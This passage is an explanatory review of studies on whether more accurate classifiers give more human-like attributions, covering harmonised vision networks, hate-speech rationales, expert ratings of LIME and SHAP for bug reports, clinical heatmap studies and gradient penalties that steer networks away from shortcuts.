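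Low agreement does not prove that the accurate networks had worse reasons, because they might have found other evidence that is just as good. Fel and colleagues accept this possibility but consider it equally likely that the best networks had learned shortcuts in ImageNet.

### Harmonised networks

Fel and colleagues then tested whether networks have to give up agreement with people to become more accurate. They trained four networks with a loss that also penalises differences between the network's saliency map and the human one:

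$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 \sum_i \big\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\| + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $g$ is the network's saliency map and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ reduces a map to the $i$-th of several resolutions, so the network has to match both the general location and the details. The function $z$ rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign replaces negative values with 0, so only the more important areas count. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The researchers left out the map term for training pictures that had no human map.

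The resulting networks are called harmonised. A vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% when it was harmonised, and its accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly. EfficientNetB0 agreed with people much more than before but was hardly more accurate.

A network trained to produce human-looking gradients might do so without changing what it relies on. But the harmonised transformer also became much more similar to people in the experiment with hidden pixels, which was not part of its training. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that harmonised networks were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. These results suggest that the training changed more than the heatmaps.

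The output of a 1-Lipschitz network can never change by more than its input does, so a tiny change in a picture cannot have a large effect. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis, reports that these networks are more robust and that their explanations agreed better with people's. Agreement can therefore improve even when training doesn't use human maps.

### Newer networks

Linsley and colleagues repeated the comparison on hundreds of networks from a public library, many of them much more accurate than those tested in 2022. About 30% of the networks were as accurate as people on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet. Agreement with the ClickMe maps again rose with accuracy up to a point and then fell.

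The curve is harder to interpret because the network at its turning point, a Wide ResNet50, had undergone adversarial training, which means training on pictures altered to fool the network. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 11 adversarially trained networks with ordinary versions. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy from 82% to 74% and raised the share of decisions based on shape instead of texture from 29% to 72%. If it also makes saliency maps more human-like, the curve may peak at middling accuracy only because adversarially trained networks have middling accuracy. In the 2022 comparison, however, DenseNet121, an ordinary convolutional network, scored highest, so adversarial training probably does not fully explain the peak.

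Linsley and colleagues found a similar curve without using heatmaps, by testing how well activity inside each network predicted monkey neurons' responses to the same pictures. Predictions improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network more accurate than people, predicted the responses no better than a small network from 2019. This makes it less likely that noisy saliency maps alone explain the fall in agreement, although a network that resembles a monkey's brain doesn't necessarily have sound reasons for its classifications.

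How researchers process the maps can also affect agreement scores. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared where models' attention fell in a picture with where people looked. Blurring the models' maps raised every model's agreement by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points. The models' ranking stayed the same when each had its best amount of blur, so in that study a lack of smoothness did not explain why some models did worse.

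Hesse and colleagues' main results run in the opposite direction to those of the two ClickMe studies. Across 326 networks, they found that the more accurate ones depended less on the background, as measured by how far accuracy fell when each picture's background was replaced with one from another class. This is direct evidence about what the networks used, and it counts against the idea that accurate networks differ from people mainly because they rely on the background. The networks may instead rely on parts of the object that people consider less important.

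Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked whether people can understand the features that recent networks use. They broke down the internal activity of six vision transformers into separate features and showed people pictures that activated each one. Participants then either clicked where they thought the feature would appear in a new picture or described the feature in words. The analysis covers 377 participants.

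On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger of two transformers trained with ordinary labels scored 86. Four newer models of the same size class, including DINOv3 and SigLIP, were more accurate on ImageNet but scored between 71 and 80. Across the six models, the correlation between accuracy and the clicking score was −0.48. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's capability and its interpretability are largely independent. Six models are too few to establish this, since a correlation would have to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant. Their data are better evidence against a strong positive relationship than against a negative one.

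People found features easier to understand when the features responded to a small area of the picture. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, scored about 9 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2. Features were not clearly easier to understand in models that more closely matched people's judgments of which parts of a picture matter. A heatmap can cover a dog's face, as an expert would want, while the network responds to something in the face that nobody can name.

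### Equal accuracy on hate speech

Text classifiers offer a simpler test, because annotators can mark the exact words that justify a label. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected about 20,000 social media posts for *HateXplain* and asked annotators to label each as hateful, offensive or normal and to highlight the words behind their decision. They found that models with very good classification scores did not score highly for plausibility or faithfulness. In one example, BERT relied on several of the words the annotators highlighted but still gave the wrong label, while other models gave the right label based on different words.

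In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on these posts in many ways, all of which used the highlighted words in some form. They then compared the words that received the most attention in each model with those that people had highlighted. Their overlap score runs from 0 to 1 and counts a match only if the two sets of words overlap sufficiently. Here are some of the results:

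| Version of BERT | Accuracy | Overlap with people |
|---|---|---|
| Original HateXplain method | 69.8% | 0.120 |
| Trained first to predict hidden highlights | 70.4% | 0.141 |
| Trained to match attention to majority highlights | 69.6% | 0.539 |
| Trained to match attention to randomly sampled highlights | 65.9% | 0.557 |

The first three versions differ by less than one point in accuracy, but the third has more than four times the overlap of the first. The version with the greatest overlap is the least accurate. Across all ten versions for which Muscato and colleagues report both scores, the correlation between accuracy and overlap is −0.45, which is not statistically significant. On a Portuguese dataset, two versions with accuracies of 89.6% and 90.4% have overlaps of 0.105 and 0.716.

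Attention is a doubtful guide to what a language model used, so these figures measure only plausibility. But they show that developers can change plausibility a great deal with almost no effect on accuracy. Developers can also trade some accuracy for more plausible explanations. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024), a method of this kind produced more plausible LIME explanations than the original HateXplain method, but with lower accuracy.

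### Whether quality rises and then falls

These findings could both hold if attribution quality rises with accuracy at first and falls once networks become very accurate. The seven networks of Jia and colleagues are old designs, so they could belong to the rising part, and the best networks in the ClickMe studies would belong to the falling part. This is plausible for object recognition, because early networks may have differed mainly in how well they detected an object at all, and later ones in how much evidence they used besides the object.

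However, the studies also measured quality in ways that can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. Suppose that a picture of a bird has six regions. An expert mask covers the four that belong to the bird, while the players of a game rank the regions by importance, with 1 as the most important:

| Region | Mask | Players' rank | Rank in network A | Rank in network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
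| Head | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Neck | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Body | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Tail | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Grass | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Sky | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Network A ranks every part of the bird above the background, so its AUC is 1, but its rank correlation with the players is only 0.43 because it ranks the tail first. Network B ranks the grass above the body and tail, so its AUC is 0.75, but its correlation with the players is 0.83. If newer networks tend to be like A, they would score higher than older ones on Jia and colleagues' method and Hesse and colleagues' background test, but lower on the ClickMe comparison. That would explain the difference without any rise and fall in the soundness of the networks' reasons.

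The studies also use different datasets. An accuracy of 76% on 200 kinds of birds is not equivalent to 76% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so no single turning point could apply to both. The networks in the ClickMe studies also differ in size, design and training data, any of which could affect the maps. Comparisons that change only one of these factors are more informative, and they suggest that accuracy itself does not determine agreement.

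Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They varied how much training rewarded a network for predicting labels and how much for modelling what pictures look like. Agreement with the ClickMe maps was highest when predicting labels had a weight of 0.7 and modelling pictures had 0.3. With labels alone, the usual way to train for accuracy, the networks' attribution maps were scattered and fragmented. The network design and the data were the same throughout, so the difference must come from what the training rewarded.

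Whether accuracy and attribution quality rise together in a set of models depends largely on how developers made some of them more accurate than others. The harmonised transformer gained both accuracy and agreement with people. Among the hate speech classifiers, BERT's overlap with people changed greatly while its accuracy stayed nearly constant. More photographs of kahikatea trees from many places could improve both accuracy and attributions, whereas a hospital marker in the training data would raise the accuracy score and make the attribution maps worse.

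## How experts rate attributions for right and wrong predictions

Studies that compare models report each model's accuracy and the average quality of its attributions. Researchers can also compare the attributions for a single model's right and wrong predictions. If experts consistently rate the attributions for wrong predictions lower, users could treat a poor attribution as a sign that the label is probably wrong.

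### Bug reports in software projects

Users and developers report issues to software projects, including bugs, feature requests, questions and tasks such as updating the documentation. In *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, Ledel and Herbold (2022) planned a study of a program that tells bugs from other issues. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting any ratings.

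The program was seBERT, a language model for text about software. The researchers trained it further on issues from 38 open-source projects, with hand-checked labels. In the finished study, its accuracy was 94% and its F1 score was 0.85. They used both LIME and SHAP to explain its predictions for a tenth of each project's issues, 3,090 in all. A rating tool displayed each issue's text and highlighted the ten most important items, in red if they counted towards "bug" and in blue if against. LIME's items were single words, while SHAP's were often phrases.

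Three of the researchers rated every explanation on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Related | The important words have a clear relationship to the predicted label |
| Unambiguous | The words have one clear meaning |
| Contextual | The important words belong together |
| Insightful | The explanation offers insight into how the model works |

An explanation got +1 for each criterion that applied, 0 for each that applied partly and −1 for each that did not. The researchers added up each rater's four marks and averaged the three totals, so scores could range from −4 to 4.

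Most scores were positive, with a median of 2.67 for SHAP and 2.00 for LIME. SHAP scored higher mainly because phrases are less ambiguous than single words. For one issue, LIME highlighted "it", "same", "create" and "connection", while SHAP highlighted "the connection might change", which hints at unexpected behaviour. But the phrases also revealed which method had produced the explanation, and the researchers had predicted that SHAP would score higher. One rater scored the two methods equally well.

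### Scores for right and wrong predictions

The researchers fitted a linear model to find out how the score depended on whether the prediction was right:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1\,tp + b_2\,tn + b_3\,fp + b_4\,fn + \text{terms for the project and the order of rating}$$

Each of the four variables is 1 for predictions of its kind and 0 for all others. The estimated coefficients were as follows:

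| Outcome | True label | Model's label | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive (*tp*) | Bug | Bug | 0.658 |
| True negative (*tn*) | Not a bug | Not a bug | 0.629 |
| False positive (*fp*) | Not a bug | Bug | 0.400 |
| False negative (*fn*) | Bug | Not a bug | −0.780 |

Only the differences between these coefficients are meaningful. Every prediction has exactly one of the four outcomes, so adding 1 to all four coefficients and subtracting 1 from $b_0$ would leave every estimated score unchanged. The positive coefficient for false positives therefore does not mean that these errors improved the score. Explanations for false positives scored 0.23 points lower than those for true negatives, a small gap on a scale eight points wide. Explanations for missed bugs scored 1.44 points lower than those for bugs the model found.

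The researchers suggest that bugs have clear signs, so an explanation of why a real bug is not a bug fails to convince. If so, a low score could be a useful warning that the model has missed a bug, but it would be a poor warning of a false alarm. About 20% of all wrong predictions had explanations that scored above 3, which is close to the maximum.

The researchers had also expected explanations for true positives to score higher than those for true negatives. A program could look for signs of a bug and label everything else "not a bug", in which case an attribution method would find no words that support the second label. The difference was not significant, and the researchers conclude that seBERT had also learned the signs of other kinds of issue. The highlighted words make this plausible. In a request for better ZIP support, for example, "support" and "better" counted towards "not a bug".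 But the raters judged whether the words suited the label, and even their ratings for insight reflect only their impressions of how the model works. An explanation could therefore score well even if seBERT had relied on something other than the highlighted words.

The linear model explains only 7.1% of the variance in the scores. That figure sounds damning, but it is low partly because so few predictions were wrong. Suppose that a share $p$ of predictions is wrong and that their explanations score $d$ standard deviations lower than the others. Correctness then explains this share of the variance:

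$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)d^2}{1 + p(1-p)d^2}$$

With $p$ = 0.06 and a gap of one standard deviation, $R^2$ is 5.3%, so the average gap can be sizeable even when $R^2$ is small. But a small $R^2$ does mean that knowing whether a prediction was right helps little in predicting how the raters scored its explanation.

### From one model to others

The researchers infer from these results that more accurate models probably have better explanations than less accurate ones on the same task, but a study of one model cannot show this. Suppose a second model is ten percentage points more accurate and explanations for each kind of outcome keep the same scores. Even if it gained all ten percentage points by finding bugs that the first model had missed, the average explanation score would rise by only 0.10 × 1.44 = 0.14 points. If it gained them by avoiding false alarms, the score would rise by 0.02 points.

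The scores for each kind of outcome could also change. A model might become more accurate by relying on a product name that appears mostly in bug reports. Raters would then dislike the explanations for its right predictions, and the average score could fall. Ledel and Herbold were more careful in their preregistration, where they warned that the relationship might depend on the model, and that limits in LIME and SHAP could at some point stop explanations from improving even if predictions kept getting better.

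### Whether the raters knew the right answers

In the preregistration, Ledel and Herbold wrote that the rating tool would not display an issue's true label, because the raters were judging the explanation and not the prediction. In the published results, they give the same reason but state that the tool did display the true label. They do not mention this discrepancy in their list of departures from the plan. Their reason supports hiding the label, so the later statement may be a mistake.

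If the raters saw the true labels, they knew which predictions were wrong when they scored the explanations. Confirmation bias, the tendency to disregard information that conflicts with one's beliefs, could then have affected the scores. A rater who knows that an issue is a bug may dismiss words that count towards "not a bug", but might have accepted the same words under a different label. The scores would then partly measure whether the prediction was right, so correct predictions would score higher even if the explanations were equally good.

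This bias would not easily explain why false positives scored almost as well as true negatives, since the raters would have known about those errors too. Hiding the label would not have removed the bias, because the raters read the full text of each issue, and anyone who knows software can often recognise a bug from the description. It would have helped most with borderline cases.

### Agreement between raters

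The researchers measured the reliability of the ratings with Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ raters, it compares the variance $V_i$ of each rater's scores with the variance $V_t$ of their sum:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i V_i}{V_t}\right)$$

If raters agree, their scores rise and fall together, which makes the variance of the summed scores large and brings alpha close to 1. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.6 or 0.7, and the researchers in this study acknowledge that their alpha values were low. Almost all the correlations between pairs of raters were weak (below 0.3, by the usual convention). If all raters have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of $r$, alpha for $k$ raters simplifies to $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. With three raters and a correlation of 0.2, alpha is 0.43, and it would take ten such raters to reach 0.7.

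When the raters discussed their disagreements, they found they had read the criteria differently. Two judged all ten highlighted items. The third gave more weight to the top items, so if the first three words explained the label, odd words further down did not count against the explanation. Neither reading is wrong, but they lead to different scores for the same explanation.

Two of the three raters also became more generous over the months of rating. Between the first issue and the last, this raised the average score by an estimated 0.28 points for one and 0.62 for the other. Each rater contributes a third of that average, so their own scores probably rose by about 0.8 and 1.9 points. Each rater saw the issues in random order, so this drift added noise but should not have favoured right predictions over wrong ones.

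Noise of this kind largely averages out over 3,090 issues, and the comparison of true positives with true negatives gave the same result for each rater. Because of this noise, the researchers advise against trusting small studies of explanations. But a large sample does not correct a bias that all the raters share. All three belonged to the research team, knew its hypotheses and may have seen the true labels.

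### Dermatologists and melanoma

Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, compared heatmaps with signs that doctors use to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Their network had an accuracy of 0.81. Two dermatologists, both members of the research team, graded 100 pictures of melanomas from 0 to 2 for asymmetry and irregular borders. They graded the heatmaps for the same two properties and counted a difference of 0 as full agreement, 1 as partial agreement and 2 as none. For colour, they judged directly how well each heatmap matched the abnormal areas. They also ranked the five methods, three of which (Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM and Score-CAM) are relatives of Grad-CAM:

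| Method | Full agreement | Partial agreement | No agreement | Rank from each dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.0% | 53.6% | 6.4% | 1, 2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 36.6% | 51.4% | 12.0% | 2, 1 |
| LIME | 35.6% | 54.2% | 10.2% | 5, 4 |
| Eigen-CAM | 32.0% | 54.4% | 13.6% | 4, 5 |
| Score-CAM | 30.2% | 54.4% | 15.4% | 3, 3 |

Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues add full and partial agreement together, which gives Grad-CAM 93.6%, but a scale with only three grades makes at least partial agreement likely by chance. Two random grades, with each value equally likely, would agree fully in 33% of cases and at least partly in 78%. For asymmetry and borders, the criteria to which this calculation applies, Grad-CAM had full agreement in 43% of cases and at least partial agreement in 92%, compared with 29% and 81% for Eigen-CAM. Grad-CAM therefore did better than chance, while Eigen-CAM did about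 as well as chance.

Some of the agreement also came from the shape of the maps. LIME divides a picture into irregular patches, so its maps are nearly always asymmetric, as are most melanomas. LIME had the highest full agreement on asymmetry, 57.5%, but the dermatologists ranked it last of the four methods. Eigen-CAM often placed a large rectangle over the whole lesion, which necessarily covered any abnormal colours. The researchers point out both problems.

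To reduce confirmation bias, the dermatologists graded the pictures before they saw the maps, and graded each map without knowing which method had produced it. But the network had labelled all 100 melanomas correctly, so the study cannot show whether the maps would have looked worse for wrong predictions. If maps for benign moles that the network mistook for melanomas had matched the doctors' criteria equally well, such a match would not indicate a correct diagnosis.

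### Clinicians' ratings and their diagnoses

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, usually favorably. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 reported that explanations increased it, and 25 of the 33 that measured understanding reported an improvement. But about two thirds of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers considered only eight to have a low risk of bias.

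One of those eight shows why ratings can mislead. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI system's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap, about seven of the 875 readings, was not statistically significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the heatmaps, 31% changed for the worse.

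Ud Din and colleagues count this study among 23 in which explanations had a positive effect on diagnosis, and they cite the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. Most of that rise came from the prediction, so the count probably overstates how useful the explanations were. In another study with a low risk of bias, 45 emergency physicians received Grad-CAM heatmaps with an AI system's predictions about COVID-19 during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

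A defender of heatmaps could reply that explanations are supposed to help when the AI is wrong, and that overall accuracy hides this. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, kept the two cases apart. They asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces, before and after seeing a network's predictions. The network was right about 12 of the photographs and wrong about six. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw heatmaps and scores for regions of the face. The changes after seeing the network's output were as follows, with confidence on a scale from −2 to 2:

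| Change in | Network was | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy | Wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence | Right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence | Wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

When the network was wrong, the geneticists' accuracy fell by about 21 points whether or not they saw explanations, so the explanations did not protect them from its errors. With explanations, their confidence rose more when the network was right and fell more when it was wrong, which suggests some benefit. But the groups were small and the variation was large, so this is only weak evidence.

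The geneticists rated the usefulness of the heatmaps at −0.44 on average, on a scale from −2 to 2, and more than a third of the ratings were the lowest possible. Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless describe the response as favourable. Usefulness ratings correlated only very weakly with improvement in diagnosis (0.15).

### Whether people understand what they rate highly

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this idea to test 32 undergraduates who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and people as having a high or low income. In one task, participants studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's labels for new cases. In the other, they saw a case with the model's label and predicted whether an edit to the case would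 change the label. They did each task without explanations and then with them, so the researchers could measure what the explanations added.

The cases contained equal numbers of right and wrong predictions of each kind, so people could not succeed by guessing the true label. Of the five explanation methods, LIME improved people's predictions on the income data by 11 percentage points, and a method that compares each case with a typical example improved their predictions about edited cases by 10 points. None of the other improvements was statistically significant. Among about 20 comparisons, one is likely to be significant by chance, so these two results need confirmation.

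Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model had chosen its label. Higher ratings were not associated with better predictions. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, a range that includes zero. The method that used typical examples had the lowest average rating on the income data (4.20), although it was the one that helped with edited cases.

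Hase and Bansal told participants to ignore whether the model was right. Participants still rated explanations for right predictions slightly higher than explanations for wrong ones (4.44 against 4.12 for film reviews, 5.09 against 4.64 for incomes), but neither difference was significant. This suggests that clear instructions can keep the influence of correctness small, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

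Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. Participants saw pictures, predicted labels and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model was normal. Another had learned to rely on the background, and a third had learned from data with some wrong labels. The median ratings were:

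| Model | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the third model mainly because they could see that its labels were wrong. Most noticed that the maps for the model that relied on the background did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended that model anyway. When the maps were made with Integrated Gradients, its median rating was the same as the normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people know dogs well, and might rely less on the labels in a field they know nothing about. But experts know their field, so they are likely to recognise a wrong label without help from a map.

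This weakens the case for using ratings to check a model's reasons. Experts are least likely to need an attribution when the label is obviously wrong. A model that relies on a shortcut usually labels familiar cases correctly, so experts have no reason to suspect it from its labels on those cases.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heatmaps help people decide if a label is right. Their 320 participants saw pictures with a network's label and its confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or three similar pictures from the training set. One kind of heatmap came from a separate program that highlights the main object in a picture and has no access to the classifier. The participants' average accuracy was:

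| Additional information | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the most important pixels | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM was hardly better than a map with no information about the classifier. The labels were wrong for two thirds of the pictures in each pool, including some that the researchers had altered to fool the network. Someone who always answered "wrong" would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group judging dog breeds. Participants did not know how many labels were wrong, but their results show that people readily accept a label they cannot judge themselves.

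Heatmaps look more useful if one leaves out the altered pictures and weights the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. For everyday objects and animals, participants without heatmaps then judged 84.8% of the labels correctly, and those with heatmaps up to 88.8%. But the map that simply highlighted the main object also did well on this measure, so heatmaps may help by drawing attention to the object, regardless of what the network relied on. On dog breeds, participants did worse than a simple rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence.

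Most of these participants were not experts. The clinical studies provide little evidence that experts see more in heatmaps, although a radiologist may see more in a heatmap of a lung than a student sees in one of a dog. In a study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations they had seen.

### Designing a better study

An expert study can separate good reasons from right answers if it includes models whose reasons the researchers already know. They could train one classifier on bug reports in which a certain product name goes with the label and another on reports in which it does not, and confirm by swapping the name that only the first relies on it. They could then choose versions with the same accuracy on the usual test. Suppose that the average scores came out in one of these two ways:

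| Possible result | Sound model, right | Sound model, wrong | Shortcut model, right | Shortcut model, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters respond to correctness | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Raters respond to reasons | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A study of the sound model alone would give the same scores in both cases. An informative study would compare the two models on issues that both label correctly. It should include issues without the product name, because users often have to judge a model on cases where its shortcut is absent. To test whether scores rise with accuracy, the researchers would need many models of each kind at several levels of accuracy.

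Attributions that cannot reflect a model's reasons would make useful controls. For images, these could be maps of the main object, like those in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, or maps from a network with random weights. If experts rate the controls as highly as the model's real attributions, their ratings do not measure what the model learned.

The raters should come from outside the research team and not know the true label, the model or the attribution method. Hiding the method may require editing, such as showing LIME and SHAP results as phrases of similar length. Raters could record their own label for each case before seeing the prediction, so that the researchers can separate the effect of a wrong prediction from the effect of the rater disagreeing with it. Showing the true label to a random half of the raters would let the researchers measure how much knowing it changes the scores.

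About half of the rated predictions should be wrong, as in the tests by Hase and Bansal, because a random sample from a model with 94% accuracy would include very few errors. A trial round would show where raters read the criteria differently, such as whether a strange word ranked tenth counts against an explanation. The researchers should then report agreement for each criterion and use enough raters to make the average rating reliable.

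Ratings also need to be paired with a test of whether the expert understands the model. After rating an explanation, an expert could predict what the model would do if someone removed the product name from the report or covered the tumour in a scan. Researchers can check this prediction by running the model on the altered case, but they cannot check an opinion about whether the explanation was insightful in the same way.

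## Training models to use the features experts mark

A correlation between accuracy and attribution quality does not show that better reasons make a model more accurate. Researchers can test this by training the same network on the same data with and without a push towards the features that experts mark, as with the harmonised networks. They then need to measure separately whether the attributions moved towards the marks and whether the network does better on data where its shortcut fails.

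### A penalty on input gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built the push into the loss. For each training case $n$ and feature $d$, an expert sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if the feature should be irrelevant and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$L = \underbrace{\sum_n\sum_k -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}$$

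The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small, a common precaution against memorising. The middle term is new. Its derivative measures how much a slight change in a feature would change the log-probabilities, and multiplying by $A_{nd}$ leaves only the features marked irrelevant. Squaring makes increases and decreases count alike, and $\lambda_1$ controls the size of the penalty.

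Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones. Nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, and a small one can be appropriate when the model is confident.

In the hospital example, the most accurate probability model has log-odds $s = 1.73x_1 + 2.94x_2$, where $x_1$ is the shadow, $x_2$ is the marker, and each is +1 or −1. With two classes, the derivative in the penalty simplifies to $(1-2p)\,\partial s/\partial x_d$, where $p$ is the probability of pneumonia. If an expert marks $x_2$ as irrelevant, the penalty includes its squared derivative, which averages 7.3 over the patients. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, keeping the marker would raise the average loss from 0.142 to about 7.4, while ignoring it gives a loss of only 0.423. The loss is lower when the model gives the marker very little weight, and the label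 then follows the shadow.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with a planted shortcut, a small grey square in a random corner of each picture. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures.

| Pictures and training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No squares, usual loss | 98% | 96% |
| Squares, usual loss | 99.6% | 55% |
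| Squares, with the penalty | Not given | About 96% |

The squares raised training accuracy but sharply reduced test accuracy, and the penalty restored test accuracy. The marks in this experiment covered the shortcut exactly in every training picture, which is much more than most experts could provide.

Another experiment needed fewer marks. A network was trained to sort small coloured images into two classes, which it could do perfectly by using either the corner pixels or three pixels in the top row. It learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule, and 50 marked images (0.2% of the data) were enough if every training batch included some of them. Expert marks can therefore determine which rule a network learns when both rules are equally accurate.

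### Diseased leaves

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the idea with a plant biologist's help. They photographed discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient jelly. One set of images was in ordinary colour and the other was hyperspectral, meaning that each pixel records many wavelengths, including some that people cannot see.

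A network trained on the hyperspectral images had a balanced accuracy of 99%, which was suspiciously high because many infected leaves had no visible spots. Its Grad-CAM maps for infected leaves highlighted the agar, even when spots were visible. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently. The biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network. They penalised gradients at the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses, instead of at the pixels.

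They had no images without the shortcut, so they made some by replacing the background in the test images with a uniform value:

| Test images | Usual training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original images by four points, so a developer who tested only on those images would have rejected the better network. The sizes of the gains are uncertain because the altered images are artificial. Still, the first network's fall to 50%, the level of guessing, is good evidence that it depended on the agar.

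The penalty worked less well on the ordinary colour images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting the researchers tried fully stopped the network from using the background. They point out that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images do not contain. It is hard to train a network not to use a shortcut if the marked region contains little information it can use instead.

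Schramowski and colleagues also retrained a network on photographs that included the horses with copyright tags. Its heatmap stopped covering the tag, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The evidence is weaker here than for the leaves, because the heatmap showed input gradients, the kind of quantity the training had penalised.

### How a penalty can change only the map

A gradient is only a local slope, so a feature can have a gradient of zero at every input in the data and still decide the label. In the hospital example, suppose a network replaces the marker's contribution, $2.94x_2$, with

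$$2.94 \times \frac{3x_2 - x_2^3}{2}$$

This equals 2.94 at $x_2 = 1$ and −2.94 at $x_2 = -1$, so every patient gets the same probability as before. But the slope, $2.94 \times \tfrac{3}{2}(1 - x_2^2)$, is zero at both values, so the penalty on the marker disappears. The average loss stays at 0.142, well below the 0.423 of a model that ignores the marker. If the network can form such a curve, training favors keeping the shortcut and flattening the slope.

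Gradient saliency would then attribute every diagnosis to the shadow, although the label still follows the marker whenever the two disagree. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would expose this, because it adds up the slopes between the baseline and the input, giving the marker an attribution of magnitude 2.94 and the shadow 1.73. Changing the marker on a film and running the network again would also expose it. Training real networks doesn't always fail in this way, as the restored accuracy on the digits shows. But a change in the maps that training targets isn't enough to show that the decision rule changed.

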